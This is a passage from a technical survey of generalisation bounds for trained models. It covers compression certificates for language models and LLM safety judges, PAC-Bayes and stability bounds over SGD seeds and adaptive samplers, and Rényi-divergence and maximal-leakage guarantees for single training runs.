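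Rounding produces a file whose length grows with the number of weights, however little the model has learned. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) encodes the training process instead. A student model generates candidate training texts from a shared pseudorandom seed, and a teacher trained on real data selects which of them the student trains on. The code records only the selections. Each selection adds roughly the KL divergence of the teacher from the student to the code's length, which is a small amount when the two agree.

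For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code takes about 1 bit per weight. Substituting this into Finzi and colleagues' formula, with their other figures unchanged, reduces the penalty to about 0.7 nats. Qiu and colleagues report the best bounds so far for billion-parameter models trained at this ratio, better than those a hypothetical 4-bit rounding with no loss of accuracy would give. These bounds cover the fixed student, not the teacher. Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without producing the code, because the encoding time grows exponentially with the divergence.

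Fine-tuning allows much shorter codes, because the prior can depend on the original model and the code then only has to describe the change. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this to models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. In the most compact version, the change to an 8-billion-parameter judge takes 80 bits, made up of one 2-bit number for each of 32 layers and a common 16-bit scale. Encoding the code's length as well brings the total to 63 nats. With the paper's smallest dataset, of 792 examples, a judge with a training error of 10% would have a bound of about 27%.

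On BeaverTails, which has about 300,000 examples, the most compact judges had bounds between 16.9% and 22.6%. With this many examples, an 80-bit change adds less than one percentage point, so nearly all of the bound is the judges' own training error. Standard fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the network, gave vacuous bounds in every case, though its test error on BeaverTails was 2.1 to 6.7 points lower. These certificates apply to the fixed judge that someone deploys. They are valid only if the original model is independent of the examples used in the bound, so they would fail if the model's earlier training had included those examples.

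Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also had to account for randomness in the model's answers. The model samples each token at random, and a program checks the answers and rewards the correct ones. Adding independent Gumbel noise to every token's score and choosing the token with the highest total reproduces this sampling exactly. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the weights. The certificate therefore covers fixed weights with random outputs, and sampling more answers per prompt shrinks the part of the penalty that comes from the noise.

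Zhu and colleagues compressed the change made by fine-tuning by a factor of 14,796 on average and kept 84–97% of standard LoRA's performance. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the original model's and within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

None of these compression bounds refers to the distribution of models over training seeds. The seed influences which model the analyst compresses, but the bound treats that model like any other with a code of the same length. The bounds also don't generally replace a test set. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) describes the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) observes that most non-vacuous certificates still rely on weight noise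 or compression. Its alternative certifies the deployed network without measuring the complexity of the weights, but it needs held-out data.

### Blocks of data

For a deterministic algorithm with continuous data and weights, I(W;S) is infinite, so the expected divergence is infinite for every prior. In February 2026, Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026), in *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, showed how to avoid this by dividing the sample into blocks S₁, S₂ and so on, each with m examples. ("MAC" stands for "mean approximately correct", because the bound concerns the average gap.) Let P_{W|Sⱼ} be the distribution of the output when only block j is known and the other examples vary. For a loss in [0, 1],

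E[L(W) − L_S(W)] ≤ sqrt( (1/(2n)) Σⱼ E[KL(P_{W|Sⱼ}‖P)] ).

(The printed bound has 4n instead of 2n, but 4n does not follow from Pinsker's inequality.) With the best prior, each term becomes I(W;Sⱼ), the mutual information between the output and one block. The result applies Bu and colleagues' idea of treating examples separately to PAC-Bayes and lets the analyst choose the block size.

Frey and colleagues' example is the sample mean of normal data with variance 1, under a squared error capped at 1. When one block of m examples is known, the other n − m still act as noise, and the expected divergence is m/(2(n − m)) for a suitable prior centred on the true mean. Adding up the n/m blocks gives a bound of 1/(2√(n − m)). At n = 10,000, this is 0.0050 for single examples and 0.0071 for two blocks of 5,000. The ordinary bound uses one block of 10,000 and is infinite. Because the prior depends on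 the true mean, applying the method to real data requires some knowledge of D.

They also proved that the block version cannot have the main advantage of ordinary PAC-Bayes, a high-probability guarantee that loosens the bound only slightly. In the ordinary kl bound, the coefficient of ln(1/δ) is 1/n. If the blocks are a vanishing share of the sample, no general block bound can have a coefficient that shrinks faster than about 1/ln n. Their counterexample is an algorithm that overfits badly on a few rare samples and has zero loss on all others. Checking the blocks of the actual sample does not help, because the sum of the block divergences is only of order ln n even on the bad samples.

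## PAC-Bayes and stability bounds on the seed itself

London treats the trained model as a deterministic function A(S, R) of the data S and the seed R, and puts the prior and posterior on the seed. The bound then requires only the density of R, not that of the trained weights. If R is the minibatch order, the programmer chose its distribution and can write it down.

### Why zero divergence is not enough

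Let P be a prior over seeds and Q a posterior, which may depend on the sample. London bounds the gap averaged over seeds drawn from Q,

G(Q) = E_{R∼Q}[L(A(S,R)) − L_S(A(S,R))].

Ordinary SGD draws its minibatch order from the same distribution whatever the data contain. If that distribution is the prior P, the posterior Q equals P and the KL divergence is zero. This means only that the seed does not depend on the data, whereas zero divergence between distributions over weights would mean that the model does not either. A program that stores its training set in a table and guesses on all other inputs also has zero divergence, but with ten classes its generalisation gap is 0.9.

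The usual PAC-Bayes proof starts from a fixed model, whose losses on the n examples are independent. This step fails when only the seed r is fixed, because the model A(S, r) still changes with S, so its training losses depend on one another. London limits how much the model can change with S by requiring the algorithm to be stable.

### Replacing one example or one step

An algorithm has data stability β_S if replacing one training example changes its average loss on any example z by at most β_S. For all samples S and S′ that differ in one place,

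|E_R[ℓ(A(S,R), z) − ℓ(A(S′,R), z)]| ≤ β_S.

Order stability β_V concerns the seed. For any sample S, any example z and any two minibatch orders v and v′ that differ at one of the T steps,

|ℓ(A(S,v), z) − ℓ(A(S,v′), z)| ≤ β_V.

A weaker form of data stability averages over samples as well as seeds, and considers only the loss on the replaced example. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample with a fresh example in place of Zᵢ. The average stability β_avg is the smallest number for which, for every i,

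E|ℓ(A(S,R), Zᵢ) − ℓ(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾,R), Zᵢ)| ≤ β_avg.

Both forms of data stability limit the expected gap. The model trained on S⁽ⁱ⁾ is trained without Zᵢ, so its average loss on Zᵢ is its expected loss. For the model trained on S, the loss on Zᵢ is part of the training loss. Averaging the difference between these two losses over i gives the expected gap, which is therefore at most β_avg and at most β_S.

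The measured gap of a real network also gives a minimum value for its β. The Inception network has a gap of 0.14 on true labels, so its β_avg is at least about 0.14. Its β_S must also cover random labels, so it is at least about 0.90.

### London's three theorems

All three theorems below assume a loss in [0, 1]. The first needs only average stability. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

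G(Q) ≤ sqrt( ((χ²(Q‖P) + 1)/δ) · (2/n + 12β_avg) ),

where χ²(Q‖P) + 1 is the average under P of the squared density ratio Q/P. The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate this ratio from the squared gap. An earlier lemma by André Elisseeff and others limits the mean squared gap to 2/n + 12β_avg, and Markov's inequality turns that mean into a statement about most samples.

Because this χ² theorem relies on Markov's inequality, its bound is much looser at high confidence. With Q = P, n = 50,000 and β_avg = 2/n, the bound is 0.10 at δ = 0.05 and 0.72 at δ = 0.001. Since β_avg is at least the expected gap, the bound is also vacuous for any algorithm whose expected gap exceeds δ/12. At 95% confidence that threshold is 0.4 percentage points, and most image classifiers have larger gaps.

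London's KL theorem depends only logarithmically on δ, but it requires both β_S and β_V, and a prior that draws the parts of the seed independently. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every Q satisfies

G(Q) ≤ β_S + sqrt( 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ)) · ((1 + 2nβ_S)²/n + 4Tβ_V²) ).

The proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan formula to seeds instead of models, then reveals the n examples one at a time, followed by the T steps of the order. Each example can shift the gap by at most 2β_S + 1/n, and each step by at most 2β_V. The squares of these limits add up to the last factor in the bound. The prior must draw the steps independently because otherwise revealing one step would change the distribution of the later ones.

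With uniform sampling and n = 50,000, this bound is vacuous once β_S exceeds about 0.0008. The bound multiplies β_S by 2n and then divides by √n, so it contains about 2√n times β_S. *Toward Better PAC-Bayes Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Zhou, Lei and Kabán, 2023) improves such bounds by up to a factor of √n, ignoring logarithms. Its bounds assume that large values of the stability parameter are exponentially rare, and they no longer require strong convexity.

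Both of these theorems still average over seeds. London's single-draw theorem, for the one model that a run returns, changes ln(2/δ) to ln(4/δ) in the KL theorem and adds

β_V · sqrt(2T ln(2/δ)).

It also requires both the prior and the posterior to draw the steps independently, which excludes any sampler whose next choice depends on earlier ones.

### A strongly convex example

London establishes both kinds of stability for SGD with one example per step when the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least γ in every direction. Suppose also that no gradient is longer than λ, that the gradient changes by at most s times the distance moved, and that the step size at step t is 1/(γt + s). Then

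β_S ≤ 2λ²/(γn) and β_V ≤ 2λ²/(γT).

If two runs use orders that differ only at step k, that step separates their weights by at most 2λ times the step size. Strong convexity means that each later step brings the weights closer together. Earlier steps are larger, but more steps follow to shrink their effect. These two effects cancel, so the final distance is at most 2λ/(γT) for every k. Multiplying this distance by λ bounds the difference in loss. Under uniform sampling, each example appears in T/n steps on average, which gives the bound on β_S.

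Let λ = γ = 1, n = T = 50,000 and δ = 0.05. Both stability limits are 0.00004. In the KL theorem, the data contribute 25/50,000 and the order contributes 16/50,000, which together make 0.00082. For uniform sampling the divergence is zero, and the bound is

0.00004 + sqrt(2 × 3.69 × 0.00082) = 0.078.

If the sampling distribution depends on the data and diverges from uniform by 100 nats, 3.69 becomes 103.69 and the bound is 0.41. For a single run with uniform sampling, the bound is 0.11.

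A divergence of 100 nats over 50,000 draws allows very little adaptation. Drawing a tenth of the examples 22% more often than the rest produces roughly that much. Drawing that tenth twice as often as the rest produces about 1,500 nats, which makes the bound vacuous.

The assumptions are also restrictive. The gradients of a strongly convex loss grow with distance, so the loss can satisfy the gradient limit only in a bounded region, here one with a diameter of at most 2. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and London does not know whether order stability can hold for them, which leaves only the χ² theorem. London notes that a known stability limit for step sizes η/t can be inserted into this theorem, but does not carry out the substitution. With λ = s = 1, n = T = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, it gives a bound of 0.18, but the weights can move a total distance of only 1.1. At η = 1, the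 bound is vacuous.

### A sampler that learns which examples are hard

London's adaptive sampler gives every example a weight q, initially 1, and draws examples with probability proportional to their weights. After each update on an example, it computes a utility u, for instance 1 if the model still misclassifies the example and 0 otherwise. It then changes that example's weight to

q^κ · exp(a·u).

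The amplitude a controls how strongly an error raises the weight, and the decay κ, between 0 and 1, gradually reduces the effect of old errors. With a = 0.1 and κ = 0.5, one error raises a weight from 1 to 1.11, and repeated errors can't raise it above 1.22. The rule approximates a trade-off between favouring useful examples and staying close to a flattened version of the current distribution. With the weights stored in a binary tree, drawing one of 50,000 examples takes about 16 steps, as does updating a weight.

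For a non-negative utility, London bounds the divergence from uniform sampling by

KL(Q‖P) ≤ (a/(1 − κ)) · Σₜ E[uₜ],

where the sum runs over all steps but the last. If the utility is the loss, a model that quickly fits all its training examples stops adding to the divergence. The bound can be loose, however. With the settings above and errors on 10% of 50,000 draws, it gives 1,000 nats. But the log weights span a range of at most 0.2, which limits the divergence to 0.2²/8 = 0.005 nats per draw, or 250 nats in total.

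London tested the sampler on CIFAR-10 with a network of four convolutional layers and one hidden fully connected layer, using batches of 100. The tests combined two utilities, the 0–1 loss and one minus the predicted probability of the correct label, with two update rules, SGD and AdaGrad (a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight). Over ten runs with different seeds, every adaptive version fitted the training data faster than the same setup with uniform sampling. With AdaGrad, adaptive sampling also modestly but consistently improved test accuracy early in training.

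Raising the amplitude made training faster still but lowered test accuracy, as the divergence bound would suggest. The sampling distribution moved away from uniform in the early iterations, when the network made many errors, and moved back towards it as the training loss settled. These results support only the qualitative prediction. London reports no numerical bound for the network, and the KL theorem does not cover it.

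*Randomized Pairwise Learning with Adaptive Sampling* (Zhou, Lei and Kabán, 2025) extends the combination of PAC-Bayes and stability to losses on pairs of examples, as in learning to rank. The usual argument doesn't apply here because pairs that share an example are not independent. The paper's guarantees allow any data-dependent sampling scheme and apply to smooth and non-smooth convex problems.

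### Choosing the best of 1,000 seeds

Suppose we draw 1,000 minibatch orders independently from P, train on each, and keep the model with the lowest training loss. The selected order depends on the data, so its distribution Q differs from P. An order v can be selected only if it is drawn at least once, which has probability at most 1,000 · P(v). Hence Q(v) ≤ 1,000 · P(v) for every order v, and the divergence of Q from P is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

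In the strongly convex example, this raises the KL theorem's bound from 0.078 to 0.13. The χ² theorem's bound rises much more, from 0.10 to 2.3, because χ²(Q‖P) + 1 can be about 500. The KL penalty is small because the choice is among random draws. Searching all 50,000^50,000 possible orders for the best one could raise it to 541,000 nats.

The figure of 0.13 is still an average over repetitions of the whole selection. A direct argument covers the model actually kept, if each run makes a single pass through the data in shuffled order. Every example then appears in exactly one step. By the calculation above, replacing it changes the loss by at most 2/n, whatever the order. Each order thus defines a deterministic algorithm with stability 0.00004. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions that change little when one input changes, limits the gap of a single run to

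0.00004 + 5 · sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) = 0.027.

Dividing δ by 1,000 makes the bound hold for all the runs at once, and it rises to 0.050. The rule for choosing among the models can then be anything. The argument does require the following:

- the seeds are independent of the data;
- their number is fixed in advance, so nobody keeps adding runs until one looks good;
- every run is stable on its own, not just on average over seeds.

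*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) gives a bound that does not depend on the number of seeds. The bound is for a set of models that may depend on the sample, such as all the models that a single pass could produce under different orders of the examples. The set is stable if, after one example changes, every model in the old set has a counterpart in the new set with nearly the same losses. In the strongly convex example, the model trained on the changed sample in the same order is such a counterpart.

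The bound holds for every model in the set and includes the gap between the highest and lowest losses those models have on a training example, averaged over the examples. If that average gap is 0.01, the bound is 0.037 however many orders of the training data there are. But the gap has to cover the models from every order, including one that presents all the cat examples last.

### Where the stability of SGD comes from

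In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer showed that SGD is stable for convex losses even without strong convexity. Run SGD with the same seed on two samples that differ in one example. At each step, both runs use the same example with probability 1 − 1/n. If the loss is convex and the step size is at most 2/s, this step cannot increase the distance between their weights. With probability 1/n they use the differing example, and the distance grows by at most 2ηₜλ. Summing over steps gives

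β_S ≤ (2λ²/n) · Σₜ ηₜ.

For λ = 1, n = 50,000 and a constant step size of 0.01, the limit is 0.02 after one pass and 1 after 50. Without convexity, an ordinary gradient step can move the two runs further apart, and the known guarantees require step sizes that shrink roughly as 1/t.

*Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) derives stability bounds that depend on the data distribution. In the version for convex losses that London quotes, √(2s × expected loss of the initial model) replaces one factor of λ. With s = λ = 1 and an initial loss of 0.02, this bound is a fifth of the one above. A good starting point thus makes SGD more stable, an effect that worst-case stability cannot capture.

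Hardt and colleagues' guarantee concerns the average over both samples and minibatch orders. Nikolakakis, Karbasi and Kalogerias (2023), in *Select without Fear*, prove the same limit for every schedule that does not depend on the data, including a fixed cycle through the examples and the use of the full training set at every step. For convex losses they also prove a lower bound. For each schedule, the largest expected gap over all problems of this type lies between

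(λ²/(2n)) · Σₜ ηₜ and (2λ²/n) · Σₜ ηₜ.

One pass at a step size of 0.01 gives limits of 0.005 and 0.02. Since the two limits differ only by a factor of four, no schedule has a much better worst case than another. Random minibatches may still reduce the training loss faster, but for this class of problems their randomness does not substantially improve the guarantee on the gap.

Uniform stability is not enough to prove this result for fixed schedules. One counterexample uses the loss wz, with a single weight w and examples z equal to 1 or −1, and one pass through the data in a fixed order with step sizes 0.1/t. Replacing the first example with its negative changes the final weight by 0.2, however large n is, so β_S is at least 0.2. The average example has far less influence because most examples come late, when steps are small. Averaging over the position of the replaced example gives a bound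 of 0.00005 for n = 50,000. Nikolakakis and colleagues use such averages, so their guarantees bound the expected gap over samples rather than the gap on most samples.

These results do not cover adaptive samplers, whose orders depend on the data. For non-convex losses with bounded gradients, they include an upper bound for all schedules but leave open whether a matching lower bound holds.

### From expected gaps to most samples

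For a deterministic algorithm, or for SGD with a fixed seed, McDiarmid's inequality has long given a high-probability bound, but that bound multiplies β_S by about √n. In convex problems, the best trade-off between training loss and stability often puts β_S near 1/√n, which makes the bound vacuous.

Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, reduced the factor to logarithms. Up to a constant, their bound is

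β_S · ln n · ln(n/δ) + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/n).

They also show that, for most standard ways of drawing batches, the stability of gradient descent varies little from one seed to another. This gives a bound that holds for most seeds as well as most samples, and adds at most another logarithm. They criticise London's approach because it requires independent draws and adds a factor of √T, which comes from summing the effects of T separate steps.

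Later work by Olivier Bousquet and others replaced ln(n/δ) with ln(1/δ) but kept the factor ln n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, removed it. Earlier proofs divided the sample repeatedly into blocks and added up an error for each of about log₂ n levels. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen handle all pairs of examples in a single estimate, weighting each pair by the square of its influence. For a deterministic algorithm with a loss in [0, 1], they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

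|L(W) − L_S(W)| ≤ 84β_S · ln(e²/δ) + 2 · sqrt(v · ln(e²/δ)/n) + 4 · ln(e²/δ)/n,

where v is the variance of the trained model's loss on new data.

They also construct a stable algorithm that shows that the dependence on β_S, n and δ is the best possible up to constants. The constants matter at n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, where the new theorem multiplies β_S by about 420, compared with 607 for McDiarmid's inequality. With a million examples, the factors are 420 and 2,716. For a single pass in the strongly convex example, the new bound is 0.027 and the two-sided version of the old bound is 0.030.

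The theorem also allows each example to have its own stability limit and uses the root mean square of these limits. This helps when SGD draws examples with replacement. In 50,000 draws from 50,000 examples, the most frequent example typically appears seven or eight times, but the root mean square number of appearances is only 1.4.

### Every seed or an average over seeds

The deterministic theorem applies to any fixed seed for which the training run is stable. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen give a second version for algorithms that are stable only on average over seeds. It assumes that when two runs on neighbouring samples share a seed, the root mean square change in loss over seeds is at most β_S. The same expression, with v averaged over seeds, then bounds the root mean square of the gap over seeds, with high probability over the sample.

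*Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for L₂-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Yuan and Li, 2022) assumes even less. It averages the squared change in loss over samples and test examples as well as seeds. If the root mean square change is at most β₂ and the loss is in [0, 1], the expected absolute gap over samples and seeds is at most 3β₂ + 2/√n. With n = 50,000 and β₂ = 0.00004, this is 0.009. By Markov's inequality, the gap is then at most 0.18 for 95% of runs. For 99.9% of runs, the same inequality gives a bound of about 9, which is useless because the gap cannot exceed 1.

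To reach high confidence, Yuan and Li change the algorithm. They divide the data into K disjoint parts, train a model on each, and keep the one whose training loss is closest to its loss on the remaining parts. For δ = 0.05, nine parts are enough. But with 50,000 examples, each model then trains on only about 5,560, and the other 44,440 already serve as its test set. With these test sets, Hoeffding's inequality alone is enough to bound the error rates of all nine models to within 0.8 percentage points.

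The guarantees therefore differ in what they average over:

| Result | Samples | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| London, χ² and KL theorems | Most | Average under Q |
| London, single-draw theorem | Most | Most, if draws are independent |
| Hardt and colleagues | Average | Average |
| Nikolakakis and colleagues | Average | Every order chosen without the data |
| Feldman and Vondrák, for SGD | Most | Most |
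| Yuan and Li, original algorithm | Average | Average |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, deterministic | Most | Any fixed seed with a stable run |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, randomised | Most | Root mean square |

The difference between the last two rows matters most when someone selects one run from many. A root mean square gap of 0.027 allows one seed in a hundred to have a gap of 0.27. Choosing the run with the lowest training loss among 1,000 may favour those seeds, since overfitting lowers the training loss. The root mean square gap of the selected model can be up to √1000 times as large, which gives 0.86. If every run is stable on its own, the bound of 0.050 applies to the selected model.

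## Rényi divergence and guarantees for a single training run

Someone who trains one network and deploys it needs a guarantee for that network. A bound on the average generalisation gap gives one only through Markov's inequality. If the average absolute gap over samples and seeds is at most 0.01, then at most 10% of runs have a gap above 0.1 and at most 1.25% have a gap above 0.8, but the bound doesn't rule out such runs.

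Measurements suggest that real training is better behaved than this. In the comparison of 4,000 runs described at the start, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points after 64 passes and 0.45 after 4 passes. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the worst of 4,000 runs is about 0.6 points below the average in the first case and 1.6 in the second. Some of this spread comes from the finite test set, because two networks with the same expected loss can err on different images and so get different test accuracies. The average describes almost every run of such classifiers well, but a bound on the average does not guarantee that it will. Proving a bound for almost every run requires a measure of dependence that is highly sensitive to rare runs.

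### Rényi divergence

For any order α > 0 other than 1, the Rényi divergence of P from Q is

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) ln E_Q[(P/Q)^α].

The Rényi divergence of order α tends to the KL divergence as α tends to 1, and to the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α goes to infinity. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, compared with a fair coin, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats, the divergence of order 2 is ln 1.64 = 0.49, and the limit at infinity is ln 1.8 = 0.59.

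The divergence never decreases as α grows. E_Q[(P/Q)^α] equals E_P[(P/Q)^(α−1)], because one factor of P/Q changes the expectation from Q to P. D_α is therefore the logarithm of a power mean of the density ratio, with exponent α − 1. Power means never decrease as their exponent grows, because higher powers give more weight to the largest values.

For two normal distributions with means μ and μ′ and the same variance σ², shift the axis so that μ′ = 0. The density ratio at x is then exp((μx − μ²/2)/σ²). Under Q, x is normal with mean zero, and the average of exp(αμx/σ²) is exp(α²μ²/(2σ²)). The expectation in the definition is therefore exp(α(α − 1)μ²/(2σ²)), and in terms of the original means

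D_α = α(μ − μ′)²/(2σ²).

For two Gaussians with equal variance, the Rényi divergence of order α is α times the KL divergence. It grows without limit as α goes to infinity because the density ratio is unbounded. With many weights, the squared distance between the two mean vectors replaces (μ − μ′)² in the formula. If the variances differ, the divergence can be infinite even at finite α. For example, if P has the same mean as Q and twice its variance, the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats per weight, but the divergence of order 2 is infinite.

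### α-mutual information and maximal leakage

The α-mutual information, due to Robin Sibson, replaces the KL divergence in the definition of mutual information with Rényi divergence and uses the distribution Q over models that gives the smallest value:

I_α(S,W) = min_Q D_α(P_{S,W} ‖ P_S × Q).

At α = 1 this is I(W;S), and it grows with α. The limit at infinity is the maximal leakage. For discrete data and models it equals

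I_∞(S,W) = ln Σ_w max_s P(w|s),

where the maximum runs over all samples s that can occur. Its exponential is the largest factor by which seeing W can improve someone's chance of guessing a secret computed from S, whatever the secret is. If W can take only K values, the leakage is at most ln K.

These measures treat rare runs differently, as an algorithm from the discussion of averages and tails shows. It returns a fixed model in 95% of runs. In the other 5%, the sample determines which of exp(20,000) equally likely models it returns.

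| Order α | Information in nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 1.0001 | 2,772 |
| 1.001 | 17,001 |
| 2 | 19,994 |
| Infinity | 19,997 |

Mutual information averages the 20,000 nats over all runs. Any order noticeably above 1 counts them almost in full.

### Deriving the bound from Hölder's inequality

*Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) uses these measures to derive a guarantee for single training runs. Let E be the event that the absolute gap exceeds ε, and let 1_E equal 1 when E occurs and 0 otherwise. Let ρ(w,s) be the ratio of the joint density of the model w and sample s to the product of their separate densities. Multiplying by ρ converts an average over pairs in which the model and sample are independent into an average over real training runs, so the probability of E in training is the average of 1_E·ρ over those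 independent pairs.

Fix the model w. For α > 1, Hölder's inequality bounds the average of a product by a product of averages of powers. Since 1_E is 0 or 1, raising it to a power changes nothing, and

E_S[1_E·ρ(w,S)] ≤ P_S(E for this w)^((α−1)/α) · E_S[ρ(w,S)^α]^(1/α).

The first factor concerns a model fixed before the data arrive. If the loss is σ-sub-Gaussian, the probability inside it is at most 2 exp(−nε²/(2σ²)) for every w. The second factor, averaged over W, equals exp(((α − 1)/α)·I_α(S,W)). Together,

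P(E) ≤ [ 2 exp(I_α(S,W) − nε²/(2σ²)) ]^((α−1)/α).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the seed:

|L(W) − L_S(W)| ≤ sqrt( (2σ²/n)( I_α(S,W) + ln 2 + (α/(α − 1)) ln(1/δ) ) ).

A small α keeps the information low but multiplies ln(1/δ) by a large factor. As α tends to 1, the bound on P(E) tends to 1, so this argument gives no useful bound in terms of ordinary mutual information. At α = ∞, the information measure is maximal leakage and the factor is 1, leaving I_∞ + ln(2/δ). If the algorithm chooses from a finite class H, the leakage is at most ln|H|, and the theorem becomes the classical bound from the first section.

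### How the required sample grows with confidence

For mutual information, the best comparable inequality bounds P(E) by (I(W;S) + ln 2)/(nε²/(2σ²) − ln 2). This bound falls only as 1/n, so the required number of examples grows as 1/δ. The table gives the number of examples needed to keep the gap of a 0–1 loss below 0.1 if each measure equals 1,000 nats.

| Measure | 95% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
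|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 1.0 million | 50 million |
| α-mutual information, α = 2 | 50,300 | 50,700 |
| Maximal leakage | 50,200 | 50,400 |

As before, an average of 1,000 nats is compatible with a million nats in one run out of a thousand, so the factor 1/δ is not a defect of the proof.

Because the bound depends logarithmically on δ, choosing among seeds also loosens it only slightly. To cover the best of 1,000 runs with independent seeds on the same 50,000 examples, the analyst again divides δ by 1,000. With a Rényi divergence of order 2 equal to 1,000 nats and 95% confidence, this raises the bound from 0.1003 to 0.1010. The mutual-information bound rises from 0.45 to 14.

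### What the stronger guarantee costs

The table makes the stronger measures look better than they are, because an algorithm with 1,000 nats of mutual information may have far more maximal leakage. For the algorithm that leaks in 5% of its runs, the bound from maximal leakage at 95% confidence is 0.45, the same as the bound from mutual information.

Maximal leakage depends on the data distribution only through the set of samples that can occur. Esposito and colleagues present this as an advantage, since nobody knows the distribution of real images. But it also means that leakage is the same for true and random labels if labelling mistakes give every image at least a tiny chance of carrying any of the ten labels, because the same samples are then possible in both cases. A network that fits 50,000 random labels carries at least 115,000 nats of information about them, and leakage is never below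 mutual information, so the leakage bound is at least 1.07 on the true labels too. Uniform stability fails on this experiment for a similar reason. Finite orders of α weight samples by their probability, but using them requires knowing something about those probabilities.

Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, keep more detail by working with the whole distribution of ln ρ(W,S), whose average is the mutual information. Choose a threshold c. Either ln ρ reaches c, or the event E is at most exp(c) times as likely as it would be for independent data. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

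|L(W) − L_S(W)| ≤ sqrt( (2σ²/n)( c + ln(2/(δ − P(ln ρ ≥ c))) ) ),

for any c at which the probability in the formula is below δ. In the example, ln ρ is 20,000 in 5% of runs and 0 in the rest. At 94% confidence, a threshold just above zero is allowed and the bound is 0.007. At 95%, the threshold has to exceed 20,000 and the bound jumps to 0.45. Neither mutual information nor maximal leakage can show this jump, but computing the bound requires the distribution of ln ρ, which nobody has for a neural network.

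In some cases the stronger guarantee does not require a looser bound. Esposito and colleagues consider an algorithm that adds exponentially distributed noise to each model's training loss and returns the model with the lowest total. If the noise for model i has mean i^1.1/n^(1/3), the maximal leakage is at most 11·n^(1/3) nats, even for an infinite list of models. With n = 50,000 examples, this bound is 405 nats, and the gap is below 0.064 in 95% of runs. Xu and Raginsky had studied the same algorithm with mutual information, which is hard to compute here, so they bounded it by a sum. This sum is never larger than the leakage bound, but is clearly smaller only when the models' expected losses are small.

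Differential privacy also limits leakage to εn nats for an ε-private algorithm, but this limit can be very loose. For example, an algorithm might compute a statistic between 0 and 1 that changes by at most 1/n when one record changes, then add Laplace noise (a symmetric distribution with exponential tails) of scale 1/(nε). With ε = 0.1 and n = 50,000, the general limit is 5,000 nats, but this algorithm leaks at most ln 5,001, or about 8.5 nats.

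### Leakage in noisy gradient steps

Gaussian noise allows an equally direct calculation. Suppose an algorithm publishes a number from the interval [a, c] plus normal noise with standard deviation τ. For each published value y, take the highest density that any number in the interval could give it. Between a and c this is the peak of the normal curve, 1/√(2πτ²), and outside the interval the two tails together have area 1. The leakage is therefore at most

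ln(1 + (c − a)/√(2πτ²)).

If the leakage of each step is bounded whatever the earlier outputs were, the leakage of the whole sequence is at most the sum of those bounds. The 2023 paper *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms via Maximal Leakage* applies this to methods such as SGLD, with a limit on the length of each update.

Unlike the mutual-information bound, the leakage bound depends on the number of weights d. For gradients no longer than M, a step of size η can move the mean anywhere in a ball of radius ηM. When d is large and ηM is well below τ√d, the integral over the ball gives a leakage of about √d·ηM/τ nats per step. With a million weights, M = 1, a step size of 0.001 and β = 50,000, that is about 5,000 nats, compared with 12.5 under the mutual-information bound. The leakage bound therefore becomes vacuous after 20 steps, compared with 8,000 for the mutual-information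 bound.

A finite order avoids this problem. The divergence here is between the training path and one that has the same noise but no gradients. Each step's Rényi divergence is at most αη²M²/(2τ²) whatever the sample and the earlier weights, so these limits can be added over the path. At α = 2, the total is twice Pensia and colleagues' limit on the mutual information, which makes it 16 nats instead of 8 in their main example. The bound for 0–1 loss rises from 0.009 on average to 0.015 for 95% of single runs and 0.017 for 99.9%.

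### Conditioning on the candidates or the seed

A deterministic algorithm with continuous data usually has infinite leakage. Hellström and Durisi avoid this with the paired examples of Steinke and Zakynthinou, in which a selector J determines which member of each pair goes into the training sample. For a loss in [0, 1], they show that the loss on the unused examples differs from the training loss by at most

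sqrt( (2/n)( I_α(W;J|Z̃) + ln 2 + (α/(α − 1)) ln(1/δ) ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Replacing δ by δ/2 and adding sqrt(ln(4/δ)/(2n)) turns this into a bound on the gap itself.

As α goes to infinity, the information term becomes the conditional maximal leakage, which Hellström and Durisi prove is never larger than the ordinary maximal leakage. For the algorithm that returns the largest training point labelled 0, the ordinary leakage is infinite, but the conditional leakage, like the conditional mutual information, is at most ln(2n), or 11.5 nats for n = 50,000. The gap is then below 0.032 in 95% of runs, while the bound on the average gap is 0.021. For algorithms whose ordinary leakage is already finite, the conditional version may give a worse bound, because the constant inside its square root is four times as large.

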